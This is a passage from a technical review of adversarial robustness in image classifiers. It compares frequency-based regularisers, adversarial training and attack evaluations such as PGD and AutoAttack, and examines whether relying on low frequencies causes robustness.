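The same penalty failed on a standard convolutional network, a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, which reached only 16.9 per cent clean accuracy and 6.8 per cent under attack. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with GeLUs, smooth curves of a similar shape, the figures rose to 60.3 and 30.0 per cent, close to the results of adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the ReLU network's slopes, which jump whenever a unit switches on or off and so are hard for gradient descent to reduce. Earlier researchers mostly used ReLU networks, which may explain why the penalty had seemed much weaker than adversarial training.

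### Moving the gradient between frequencies

Krishnamachari and colleagues do not penalise the size of the gradient. They penalise the shares $P_k$ that make up a network's Fourier-sensitivity, the fraction of gradient power in each frequency band. They divide the range from 0 to $N/2$ cycles per image into low, medium and high frequencies and add one of four terms to the loss:

| Regulariser | Loss term | Bands penalised on a 32-pixel image |
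|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | $\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$ | 6 and above |
| Medium-frequency | $\sum_{k<N/6}P_k+\sum_{k>N/3}P_k$ | 1 to 5, and 11 and above |
| High-frequency | $\sum_{k<N/3}P_k$ | 1 to 10 |
| All-frequency | $\sum_{k=1}^{N/2}\tilde P_k\log\tilde P_k$ | none in particular |

Each of the four regularisers is named after the frequencies the network should remain sensitive to. They all need the same extra backward pass as the older gradient penalties.

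In the all-frequency term, $\tilde P_k$ is band $k$'s share of the total power in bands 1 to $N/2$. These bands leave out the finest diagonal patterns. The term is 0 when one band holds all the power and lowest when all bands have equal shares. For an image 32 pixels wide, which has 16 bands, the minimum is −2.77. Higher bands contain more waves, so equal shares do not mean the network is equally sensitive to every wave.

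Krishnamachari and colleagues set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 0.5, the smallest value that produced the intended profile. For the low-frequency version on CIFAR-10, doubling $\lambda$ lowered clean accuracy from 87.1 to 84.6 per cent without shifting the sensitivity further.

### Why shares do not limit the total

The shares do not depend on the gradient's overall size, so none of the four penalties limits that size. Suppose a network's gradient has a power of 1 at low frequencies and 9 at high ones. Its low-frequency penalty is 9/10. Training can lower the penalty to 1/10 by cutting the high-frequency power from 9 to 1/9, which reduces the total power from 10 to 1.1. It can also lower the penalty to 1/10 by raising the low-frequency power from 1 to 81, which increases the total to 90.

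An attacker who may add any small perturbation of L2 norm $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. In the second case, the attacker can raise it three times as much as before the penalty by using low frequencies, even though the network is now relatively insensitive to fine detail. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that PGD perturbations do follow a regularised network's frequency sensitivity in this way, but they did not report the network's accuracy under these perturbations.

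Penalising only the gradient's direction can still improve robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a transformer so that the gradient of a likely class's score lined up with a map of the edges in each image, with no penalty on the gradient's size. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.0 per cent. Large gradients would have made this impossible, so the penalty probably shrank them indirectly. The Fourier-regularisers may not have this side effect, because they favour the same frequency bands in every image, whereas the position of edges varies. Finding out would require testing them with a similar attack.

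### What the four regularisers achieved

The published tests of the Fourier regularisers use filtered images, single waves and ordinary image damage, but not attacks optimised against the network. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, first on clean images and then on images with the frequencies above a cut-off removed.

| Training | Clean | Cut-off 11 | Cut-off 7 | Cut-off 5 |
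|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| Low-frequency | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium-frequency | 90.6 | 86.3 | 71.5 | 46.2 |
| High-frequency | 93.5 | 76.4 | 34.5 | 25.1 |
| All-frequency | 87.9 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 45.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 |

On the most heavily filtered images, the low-frequency network scored 78.3 per cent and the standard one 18.6, but the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 points. The cut-off of 5 used for these images removes exactly the bands that the penalty covers, so the result confirms that the penalty works as designed and that the network can classify most images from coarse content alone. Adversarial training gave much of the same benefit without any frequency target. With three other architectures, low-frequency regularisation scored 67 to 69 per cent at this cut-off, and adversarial training 63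 to 68.

On larger images, steering sometimes raised clean accuracy. On a subset of ImageNet with 25 randomly chosen classes, the all-frequency version raised it from 84.6 to 88.5 per cent, the high-frequency version to 87.3 and the medium-frequency version to 86.2. The low-frequency version left it almost unchanged, at 84.4 per cent. Krishnamachari and colleagues conclude that using a wide range of frequencies helps with high-resolution images. However, the medium-frequency and high-frequency versions raised accuracy even though they narrow the range, so some of the gain may come from adding a regulariser when there are only 25 classes of training images.

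The single-wave test comes closest to measuring structural sensitivity. With waves of L2 norm 4, accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all frequencies, was 31.5 per cent for the standard network, 47.5 for the low-frequency network, 48.7 for the all-frequency network and 54.3 for the medium-frequency network. On SVHN, the low-frequency network raised the average from 77.4 to 91.0 per cent, but the medium-frequency and all-frequency networks lowered it to about 71.

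These averages make a low-frequency network look safer than it is, because only 96 of the 1,024 waves on a 32-pixel image are in the five lowest bands. A network could fail under all 96 and still have a high average, and an attacker needs only one wave that works. On CIFAR-10, strong waves outside those bands also caused many errors, although the penalty had reduced the share of the network's sensitivity at medium and high frequencies. Even if the network had misclassified every image under the 96 low waves, its accuracy under the others would have averaged only 52 per cent, compared with 87.1 per cent on clean images.

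Krishnamachari and colleagues also cut CIFAR-10 images into four squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall layout but keeps local detail. Accuracy fell to 66.5 per cent for the standard network and to 43.2 per cent for the low-frequency network, which therefore relied more on layout.

On the ImageNet subset with moderate image damage, the low-frequency version did best on blur with a larger $\lambda$ of 1. It scored 71.5 per cent under defocus blur, for example, against 59.2 for the standard network. The all-frequency version was better in bad weather and low contrast. It raised accuracy from 44.6 to 59.7 per cent in fog and from 40.9 to 53.0 under reduced contrast, much more than the 3.9 points it gained on clean images. Adversarial training reduced accuracy in fog to 13.7 per cent, which fits the losses that Yin and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The published results for this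 test leave out random noise, so they do not show whether the low-frequency network handled high-frequency damage any better.

### Smoothing the filters or the images

A simpler way to push a network towards low frequencies is to smooth its convolution filters, which Wang and colleagues did by making neighbouring weights more alike. This lowers a filter's gain at high frequencies, but Krishnamachari and colleagues point out that later layers can undo it. For example, a Laplacian placed after the averaging filter restores the finest checkerboard to 8/9 of its original strength. A later layer can restore a frequency only if smoothing has left some of it to amplify. A penalty on the input gradient avoids this problem because it measures the response of all the layers together.

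Another approach is to filter the training images. For low frequencies, this works about as well on clean images as the regulariser does. A ResNet-50 trained only on CIFAR-10 images that were low-pass filtered with a cut-off of 5 scored 86.6 per cent on clean images, against 87.1 per cent with low-frequency regularisation, and filtering needed no extra backward pass.

The method fails for other bands. Training on only the medium frequencies gave 33.8 per cent on ordinary images, and training on only the high frequencies gave 15.3 per cent. The corresponding regularisers gave 90.6 and 93.5 per cent. Most of a photograph's power is at low frequencies, so without them the images look almost blank. The regularisers use complete images and only discourage the network from depending on some of their content. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026)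 also studies networks biased towards particular spatial frequencies and measures their robustness to adversarial attacks.

### Matching responses to blurred images

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, train a ResNet-18 with a penalty meant to make early layers respond more to shapes, which remain after blurring, than to fine texture. In each of the first three convolutional layers, they apply the layer's filters to its input $x$ and to $x'$, a copy of $x$ with the high frequencies removed. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the two outputs, and they add it to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.2.

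Because convolution is linear, the penalty has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(x)-\mathrm{Conv}(x')=\mathrm{Conv}(x-x')$$

The difference $x-x'$ is the fine detail that blurring removes. The penalty therefore measures each layer's response to high frequencies, weighted by how much of each frequency its inputs contain. Like Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues' filter penalty, it would penalise the Laplacian far more than the averaging filter. As with weight decay, training can lower the penalty by shrinking all the weights, and batch normalisation then cancels the shrinkage. Ranabhat and colleagues do not discuss this weakness.

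Ranabhat and colleagues tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10-C with 19 kinds of damage. Average accuracy rose only from 68.3 to 68.6 per cent. Accuracy on blurred images rose by 1.9 points, to 72.8 per cent, but accuracy on noisy images fell by the same amount, to 49.6 per cent. Almost all of that fall came from impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Accuracy on images with impulse noise dropped from 53.4 to 45.9 per cent.

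Clean accuracy fell from 84.8 to 84.2 per cent. The baseline was about ten points below the best ResNet-18 in Lu's experiments, so a gain of 0.3 points might disappear with better training. A second regulariser in the same paper, which has no frequency term and pulls together the internal representations of images from the same class, did better, scoring 69.1 per cent on damaged images and 86.2 on clean ones. Ranabhat and colleagues did not test either regulariser against adversarial attacks.

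### Other regularisers from 2025 and 2026

Lu's results with weight decay were similarly mixed, with better performance on low-resolution images but worse performance under random noise. Lu also tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout limited high-frequency filter strength to 2.6 times its starting value, close to the 2.4 times under weight decay, but accuracy was slightly lower than without any regulariser (91.7 per cent against 92.0).

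*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (Martnishn and Anderson, 2026) returns to penalising the size of the gradient. It sums the squared Jacobian norms at every layer, so that training also penalises steep responses inside the network that a later layer would hide. The method replaces ReLUs with learned polynomials and carries the Jacobian forward through the network, which avoids the second backward pass but requires roughly one extra forward calculation per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

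On MNIST, the method reduced the average input gradient of a small, fully connected network with polynomials from 0.224 to 0.109 and the largest from 26.9 to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy. In a larger network, the average also fell, but the largest gradient rose from 12.5 to 19.7, and an attacker would look for such steep points. The ordinary input-gradient penalty used for comparison barely changed the small network's gradients, so it was probably too weak for a fair comparison. The MNIST networks had no convolutions, so these results do not show how the method would affect structural sensitivity.

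*The Shape of Events* (2026) steers a convolutional network indirectly, by training it to imitate a network trained on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. The first-layer filters became smoother, and the network was more robust to random noise than the baseline, especially at high frequencies. It also did better against PGD and fast gradient sign method attacks, but only for perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

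Of these recent methods, a penalty on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes overall, has the strongest claimed robustness to attacks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this penalty made networks about as robust as adversarial training did against the attacks tested. It also left most slopes in the input gradients close to zero, more than adversarial training did. Like the Jacobian penalty, it does not target particular frequencies.

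## Does lower sensitivity stop attacks optimised against the network?

Absum and the spectral norm constraint (SNC) both make networks less sensitive to single waves. Kanai and colleagues used PGD to test whether they also protect against optimised attacks. Lower sensitivity often helped against perturbations transferred from a substitute network, but it gave almost no protection when PGD attacked the regularised network directly. In networks that had also gone through adversarial training, the clearest gains were on the two simplest datasets.

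### Attacks computed on a substitute

For each target network, Kanai and colleagues trained a substitute in the same way but with different random starting weights. Two such networks have a lot in common, so this is close to the worst case for a transferred attack. The attack size limit was 0.2 (a fifth of the full brightness range) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 4/255 on the other datasets. The table shows robust accuracy as a percentage.

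| Dataset | No regulariser | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.9 | 48.9 | 66.5 | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.7 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 30.1 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 18.6 | 36.6 |
| SVHN | 54.4 | 40.5 | 52.8 | 49.1 | 46.4 |

SNC tripled robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled it on CIFAR-100. Absum raised it by about 10 points on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but by only 2 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, every regulariser lowered accuracy. The gains shrink as the attack grows. At 6/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 24.3 per cent with SNC, 8.6 per cent with Absum and 3.2 per cent without regularisation.

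Kanai and colleagues conclude that a method that protects against single waves can also protect against transferred attacks, and that wave sensitivity may be one reason attacks transfer. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well, but the weight decay results do not. On all five datasets, weight decay changed accuracy under the worst wave and accuracy under transferred PGD in opposite directions. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, but on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, weight decay lowered accuracy under transferred PGD by 14 to 17 points while slightly raising it under the worst wave.

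The test also has a design weakness, because each method had its own substitute and the networks in one row of the table therefore faced different perturbations. SNC's high score on CIFAR-10 could mean that its networks are hard to fool, or that PGD produces less effective perturbations on an SNC substitute. Attacking every target with the same perturbations would separate these explanations. It would also be closer to a real attack, since an outsider would probably train an ordinary network as the substitute.

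### Attacks computed on the network itself

The next table gives robust accuracy under white-box PGD, in per cent, for networks trained without adversarial training.

| Dataset and size limit | No regulariser | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 59.0 | 79.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 21.0 | 26.1 | 22.4 | 21.9 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 13.4 |
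| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 9.4 | 22.3 |

On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Absum's accuracy was 0.26 per cent and the unregularised network's was 0.17. Even SNC's 13.4 per cent is barely better than the 10 per cent a network would get by giving every image the same label. At 8/255, every network scored below 2 per cent. On MNIST, Absum lowered the network's accuracy by 15 points.

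The Absum figure for CIFAR-10 comes from a network trained with almost no Absum regularisation. Kanai and colleagues chose a penalty weight of $10^{-7}$ for this test, the smallest on their list and a million times smaller than in the wave test. Over the whole of training, a penalty that weak can move each filter weight by only about 0.0006. They say they selected the best setting in every experiment, so the stronger penalties presumably did no better. The MNIST result makes this less certain, because they list a penalty weight of 0.01 there, although a negligible one should have scored higher by matching the unregularised network's 73.8 per cent.

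Weight decay and L1 did better than Absum on CIFAR-10, but their penalties were 100 times and 100,000 times stronger, respectively, than in the wave test. Penalties that strong can lower clean accuracy, and Kanai and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for these networks.

### Why other directions stay open

A network can become much less sensitive to its worst wave and hardly less sensitive to PGD. To see why, take a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, which is a sum of 1,024 perpendicular waves, and let $G_k$ be the slope of the loss along wave $k$. For small perturbations of L2 norm $r$, the loss rises by about

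$$r\,\max_k|G_k|\ \text{ for the worst wave}\qquad\qquad r\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k G_k^2}\ \text{ for the worst mixture}$$

Suppose one wave has a slope of 10 and the other 1,023 have slopes of 1. The worst wave raises the loss by $10r$ and the worst mixture by $33.5r$. If a regulariser reduces the slope of 10 to 1, the effect of the worst wave falls by 90 per cent, to $r$, but the effect of the worst mixture falls by less than 5 per cent, to $32r$.

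PGD finds such mixtures automatically because it follows all the slopes at once and computes them afresh for each image. A ReLU network has a different pattern of active units for each image, so the slopes also differ, and a fixed wave can exploit only those that many images share. A regulariser can therefore remove the shared weakness while leaving those specific to each image.

This explanation also fits SNC's better results at 4/255. SNC lowers every gain above its limit, which should shrink many terms of the sum, whereas Absum directly limits only the gain on flat grey. When Kanai and colleagues changed the regulariser, the frequencies of the PGD perturbations changed and the attack still succeeded, which also supports the explanation.

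### Combining Absum with adversarial training

Kanai and colleagues then added each regulariser to adversarial training, using PGD perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and up to 8/255 on the other datasets. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under white-box PGD with the same limits.

| Dataset | No added regulariser | Weight decay | L1 | Absum | SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.86 | 85.96 | 87.06 | 90.78 | 76.92 |
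| Fashion-MNIST | 60.26 | 61.96 | 61.66 | 64.95 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.77 | 49.38 | 49.45 | 49.39 | 48.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.24 | 27.05 | 26.14 | 27.25 | 26.61 |
| SVHN | not given | 50.40 | 51.49 | 52.74 | 50.80 |

Absum gained 5.9 points on MNIST and 4.7 on Fashion-MNIST. These are the largest improvements in the table, but most of the MNIST gain may have little to do with resisting strong attacks. At a limit of only 0.05, Absum was already 4.4 points ahead. From there to 0.3, its accuracy fell by 5.2 points and the unregularised network's by 6.7. A network that had simply learned the digits better would show much the same pattern. Clean accuracy would help to show whether this happened, but the paper does not report it for the adversarially trained networks.

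On CIFAR-10, Absum gained 0.6 points over the unregularised network at an attack size of 8/255. Weight decay gained the same and L1 slightly more, so the type of regulariser made little difference. All the CIFAR networks, including the "unregularised" ones, already had weight decay of $10^{-4}$ on every weight because they overfitted easily, so the comparison shows only the effect of a little more regularisation. Absum's lead over the unregularised network grew to 1.0 point at 12/255, beyond the size used in training, and shrank for larger attacks.

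Chance could account for much of this. Kanai and colleagues tried nine penalty weights, with one run each, and picked the best. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.20 points between four training runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With that spread, picking the best of nine runs that differ only by chance would add about 0.3 points. Kanai and colleagues' own paper suggests a larger spread, because it gives two figures for the unregularised CIFAR-100 network, 26.24 per cent in the main text and 25.42 in the appendix, without explaining the difference. Absum's gain on CIFAR-100 is 1.0 point over the first figure and 1.8 over the second.

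The SVHN baseline is missing, probably because that network labelled every image "1". The nearest substitute is the network with a negligible weight decay of $10^{-7}$, which Absum beat by 2.3 points.

### Is wave sensitivity one cause of the weakness?

Kanai and colleagues infer from these results that sensitivity to single waves is one cause of convolutional networks' vulnerability. The claim is plausible and modest, since they accept that other causes exist, but the experiment with adversarial training doesn't test it properly.

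The gain under PGD would support the claim only if Absum made the adversarially trained networks less sensitive to waves and this caused the gain. Kanai and colleagues report no wave tests on these networks. On CIFAR-10, the Absum penalty was 10,000 times weaker than the one that had reduced wave sensitivity in ordinary training, so it may not have reduced sensitivity here. Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial training alone reduces sensitivity to most waves, which leaves less for Absum to remove.

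SNC should have provided a second test, because it protected best against waves on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, it gained nothing on CIFAR-10 and lost 8 points on MNIST. But the selected limit was 10 on both datasets, the loosest available. Sedghi and colleagues measured norms below 3 for the convolutions in a similar CIFAR-10 network, so a limit of 10 may never have taken effect. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore not evidence for or against the inference.

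The transferred attacks are better evidence, because the penalties in those tests were strong enough to reduce wave sensitivity and the gains on CIFAR-10 were large. They support the narrower claim that some perturbations effective against several networks exploit the same weakness as waves. The SVHN and weight decay results show that this link is unreliable.

### What stronger attacks would change

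Robust accuracy under PGD is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might fool more images. A stronger attack could not raise Absum's 0.26 per cent accuracy under white-box PGD, so its failure there is well established. The gains are less certain, because a stronger attack might reduce them.

PGD can fail even when adversarial perturbations are easy to find. If a network's gradients are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, PGD makes little progress and the network looks robust. This is called gradient masking. For example, in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, a ResNet-20 kept 16 per cent accuracy under one iterative attack with a limit of 255/255. That limit lets an attacker replace the image entirely, so accuracy should have been zero.

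Gradient-free attacks can reveal masked gradients because they estimate slopes by making small changes to the input and measuring the output. They should normally do worse than PGD. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), one such attack was weaker than PGD on every type of model tested except one, which suggests that this type had masked gradients.

AutoAttack, now the standard benchmark, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these replaces the usual loss with a ratio of gaps between class scores, which does not shrink towards zero when the network is very confident. The third looks for the nearest class boundary, and the fourth changes square patches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The variety matters because adversarial training can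 overfit to the attack it uses, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes. Kanai and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with 7 steps of PGD and tested them with 100 steps of the same attack.

Published comparisons suggest how far their figures might fall under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy about one point lower under AutoAttack than under its version of PGD. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists larger gaps for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture. One fell from 51.07 per cent under 100-step PGD to 48.10 under AutoAttack, and the other from 52.15 to 50.17. With similar drops, Absum's 49.39 per cent might become about 46 to 48. The drops for those two networks differ by about a point, which is more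 than Absum's gain on CIFAR-10, so AutoAttack could easily change the ranking of the regularisers. Absum's gain on MNIST is larger and might remain under AutoAttack.

### Attacks designed for one defence

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness that an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence, would find. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, uses AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary tests and records the lowest accuracy that either has produced. Its entries for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training, show the effect of adaptive attacks. The figures are percentages at 8/255.

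| Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.67 | 42.66 |
| The same with MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations of each hidden feature around its average. This weakens perturbations, but it also removes the gradient wherever it suppresses a variation. An attacker can recover a usable gradient by replacing the suppression step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. On RobustBench, this attack turned an apparent gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 into a loss of 0.6, and the apparent gain on CIFAR-100 also became a loss.

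Defences that use randomness are also hard to rank, because their ranking depends on the attack. *NADD* (2026) describes a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. The defence beat adversarial training under AutoAttack but did worse under a version of PGD that averages gradients over many random runs.

Absum is less likely than these defences to need such a large correction, because it changes how a network trains but adds nothing to the finished network. Ordinary PGD therefore already uses the gradients of the complete defence.

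### The best robust accuracies in 2026

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best known robust accuracy is 73.71 per cent, from a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. This large convolutional network, a WideResNet, was trained adversarially on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the highest, at 75.28 per cent, because its comparison uses AutoAttack alone. The newest networks on RobustBench still dated from 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026.

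Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. According to these formulas, robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. In a small study, people also reached only about 90 per cent on the attacked images, because some perturbations had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer applied. Matching human accuracy by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed.

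The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 appears to be 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 83.9 per cent. The previous record was 59.6 per cent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) achieved this result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with AdvXL, a method that reduces the computation needed for adversarial training enough to use it on very large models. Most of the training used small images and a two-step attack, followed by a short phase with full-sized images and three steps. The model was a vision transformer with a billion parameters, and its training data included more than a billion captioned web images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes AdvXL models in its comparison of robust image encoders.

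With the web pictures and much longer training, a larger transformer reached 68.2 per cent under 20-step PGD. Trained only on ImageNet's images, it scored 54.8 per cent and a smaller transformer scored 55.0, so size alone did not produce this result.

Robustness still reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

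The records are also evidence about whether convolution itself limits robustness. A convolutional network trained with ordinary weight decay and no penalty aimed at waves holds the CIFAR-10 record. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues found that a modern convolutional network slightly outperformed a transformer when both were trained on the standard dataset, with 54.2 per cent accuracy under PGD against 53.0 per cent. With larger models and 400 million extra images, the transformer led by 62.2 to 58.5 per cent.

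## Does relying on low frequencies cause robustness, or only accompany it?

Adversarially trained networks depend less on fine detail than ordinary ones, and the perturbations that still fool them are mostly low-frequency. If relying on low frequencies makes these networks robust, a regulariser that imposed the same reliance might give similar protection with far less computation. But adversarial training might produce robustness and low-frequency reliance separately, in which case imposing the reliance alone would do little to improve robustness.

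### The case for a cause

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, searched for the smallest perturbation that would make a CIFAR-10 network give a chosen wrong label. They measured the perturbation's half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of its power lies. They compared ordinary networks with seven adversarially trained ones and two trained to withstand common image damage. All the robust networks had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary ones, and networks with lower half-power frequencies generally took larger perturbations to fool.

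In a second test, which used no attacks, Li and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another and recorded which photograph's label the network gave. Robust networks switched to the label of the low-frequency photograph at a lower dividing frequency, so less of that photograph's detail was enough to determine their output.

These are correlations, but the same group also intervened. They put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network behind it. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel by

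$$g(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

With $\sigma=1.5$ on a 32-pixel image, the blur halves the amplitude of a wave with 4 cycles across the image, cuts that of a wave with 8 cycles to 6 per cent, and practically erases the finest stripes. The attacks computed gradients through the blur, so they accounted for it. Li and colleagues report that blurring made the network more robust to attacks and to ordinary damage, at a level comparable with more elaborate methods. Accuracy on damaged images fell again when the blur became too strong.

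Their other evidence comes from networks trained to imitate animal brains, and it is less consistent. Training a network to match recordings from the visual cortex of mice raised the perturbation size at which half of attacks succeed to 2.89/255, compared with 1.25/255 for an ordinary network. It also lowered the half-power frequency from about 14 to 10 cycles per image. Training with monkey recordings raised the perturbation size by a third, from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255, but barely changed the half-power frequency (0.316 to 0.306 cycles per pixel). Li and colleagues suggest that the monkey recordings contain other robust features that are not low-frequency.

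Other groups have found the same association. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, showed networks small patches of stripes and found that units in robust networks preferred frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in a macaque's visual cortex. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compared PGD perturbations on ImageNet for an ordinary vision transformer, an adversarially trained one, and a classifier built on the internal features of an image generator. The ordinary transformer's perturbations had the most middle-frequency content.

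### Low-frequency reliance without robustness

In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues tested the causal claim by training a ResNet-18 only on low-pass filtered images, which left it no fine detail to learn from. The table compares its CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, with that of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. "Very coarse" images keep only frequencies up to about 4 cycles in each direction, and PGD perturbations were limited to 8/255.

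| Training | Clean images | Very coarse images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.43 | 17.93 | 0.00 |
| Low-pass images only | 92.03 | 45.29 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 81.98 | 57.82 | 51.69 |

The network trained on low-pass filtered images relied on low frequencies and had almost no robustness. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, networks trained this way had zero accuracy under PGD. The attack perturbed the frequencies that the network used, as PGD does with other networks.

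This contradicts the gains from blurring less than it seems to. Li and colleagues measured the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, which can double and still be far below 8/255. They also kept the blur in place during the attack, whereas Huang and colleagues filtered only the training images. Keeping the filter would probably not have protected the second network, though, because most of the perturbation's effect came from its low-frequency part.

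The adversarially trained network was the most accurate on very coarse images, despite having the lowest accuracy on clean ones. It had therefore learned something about coarse content that the networks trained on low-pass images had not. Huang and colleagues think it learned the shapes of objects.

### The frequencies that people use

People may not rely on the lowest frequencies either. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 14 people and 76 networks on sorting greyscale photographs into 16 categories. They added noise in one frequency band at a time, each an octave wide (its top frequency is twice its bottom one), and measured how strong the noise in each band had to be to reduce accuracy to 50 per cent.

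Noise disturbed people mainly in one octave, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' sensitive band was 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. Six octaves, from 1.75 to 112 cycles, cover almost the whole frequency range of a 224-pixel image.

Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, and found that this band was wider, and so less like the human one, in the versions that were more robust to attacks. This result points against their suggestion that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, and against later work that cites their study as evidence that networks closer to the human band resist attacks better. Narrower bands were associated with a stronger shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else.

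The evidence on attacks is weak. Among the adversarially trained networks, of which there were only about ten, the width, centre and peak sensitivity of the band together explained 66 per cent of the variation in robustness. Three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation among ten networks by chance. Across all 76 networks, the width of the band did not predict robustness. The PGD limit was 0.1, about six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and most of the networks had very little accuracy left to compare.

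### Networks trained to match the human brain

Shao, Ren and colleagues (May 2026) carried out the most direct test so far in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks that an earlier project had trained both to classify photographs and to make their last hidden layer's responses to them match human brain activity recorded by fMRI.

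Each of these seven networks was matched to a different region of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that people use to recognise objects. Networks were more robust to PGD when matched to regions further along the chain, which ran from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to an area called TO. Networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses to the wrong photographs, did not show this gain. The benefit therefore came from information in the brain activity, not from the extra training goal itself.

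Shao and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network relied on by measuring the share of power in each frequency band of the PGD perturbations that fooled it. They compared these shares with those of an ordinary network and ranked the networks by the change in share and by the gain in robustness. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
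|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The more robust networks relied more on the human band and the lowest frequencies, and less on the highest ones. The pattern was much the same with other attack sizes, with an L2 limit and with the fast gradient sign method.

The correlation of 0.98 is weaker support for the human band than it looks, because the four figures are not independent. They come from the same ten or so networks, and the shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a fall in one band's share raises the combined share of the others. Like Fourier-sensitivity, the shares also leave out the overall size of the network's gradient.

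### Imposing a preference for chosen frequencies

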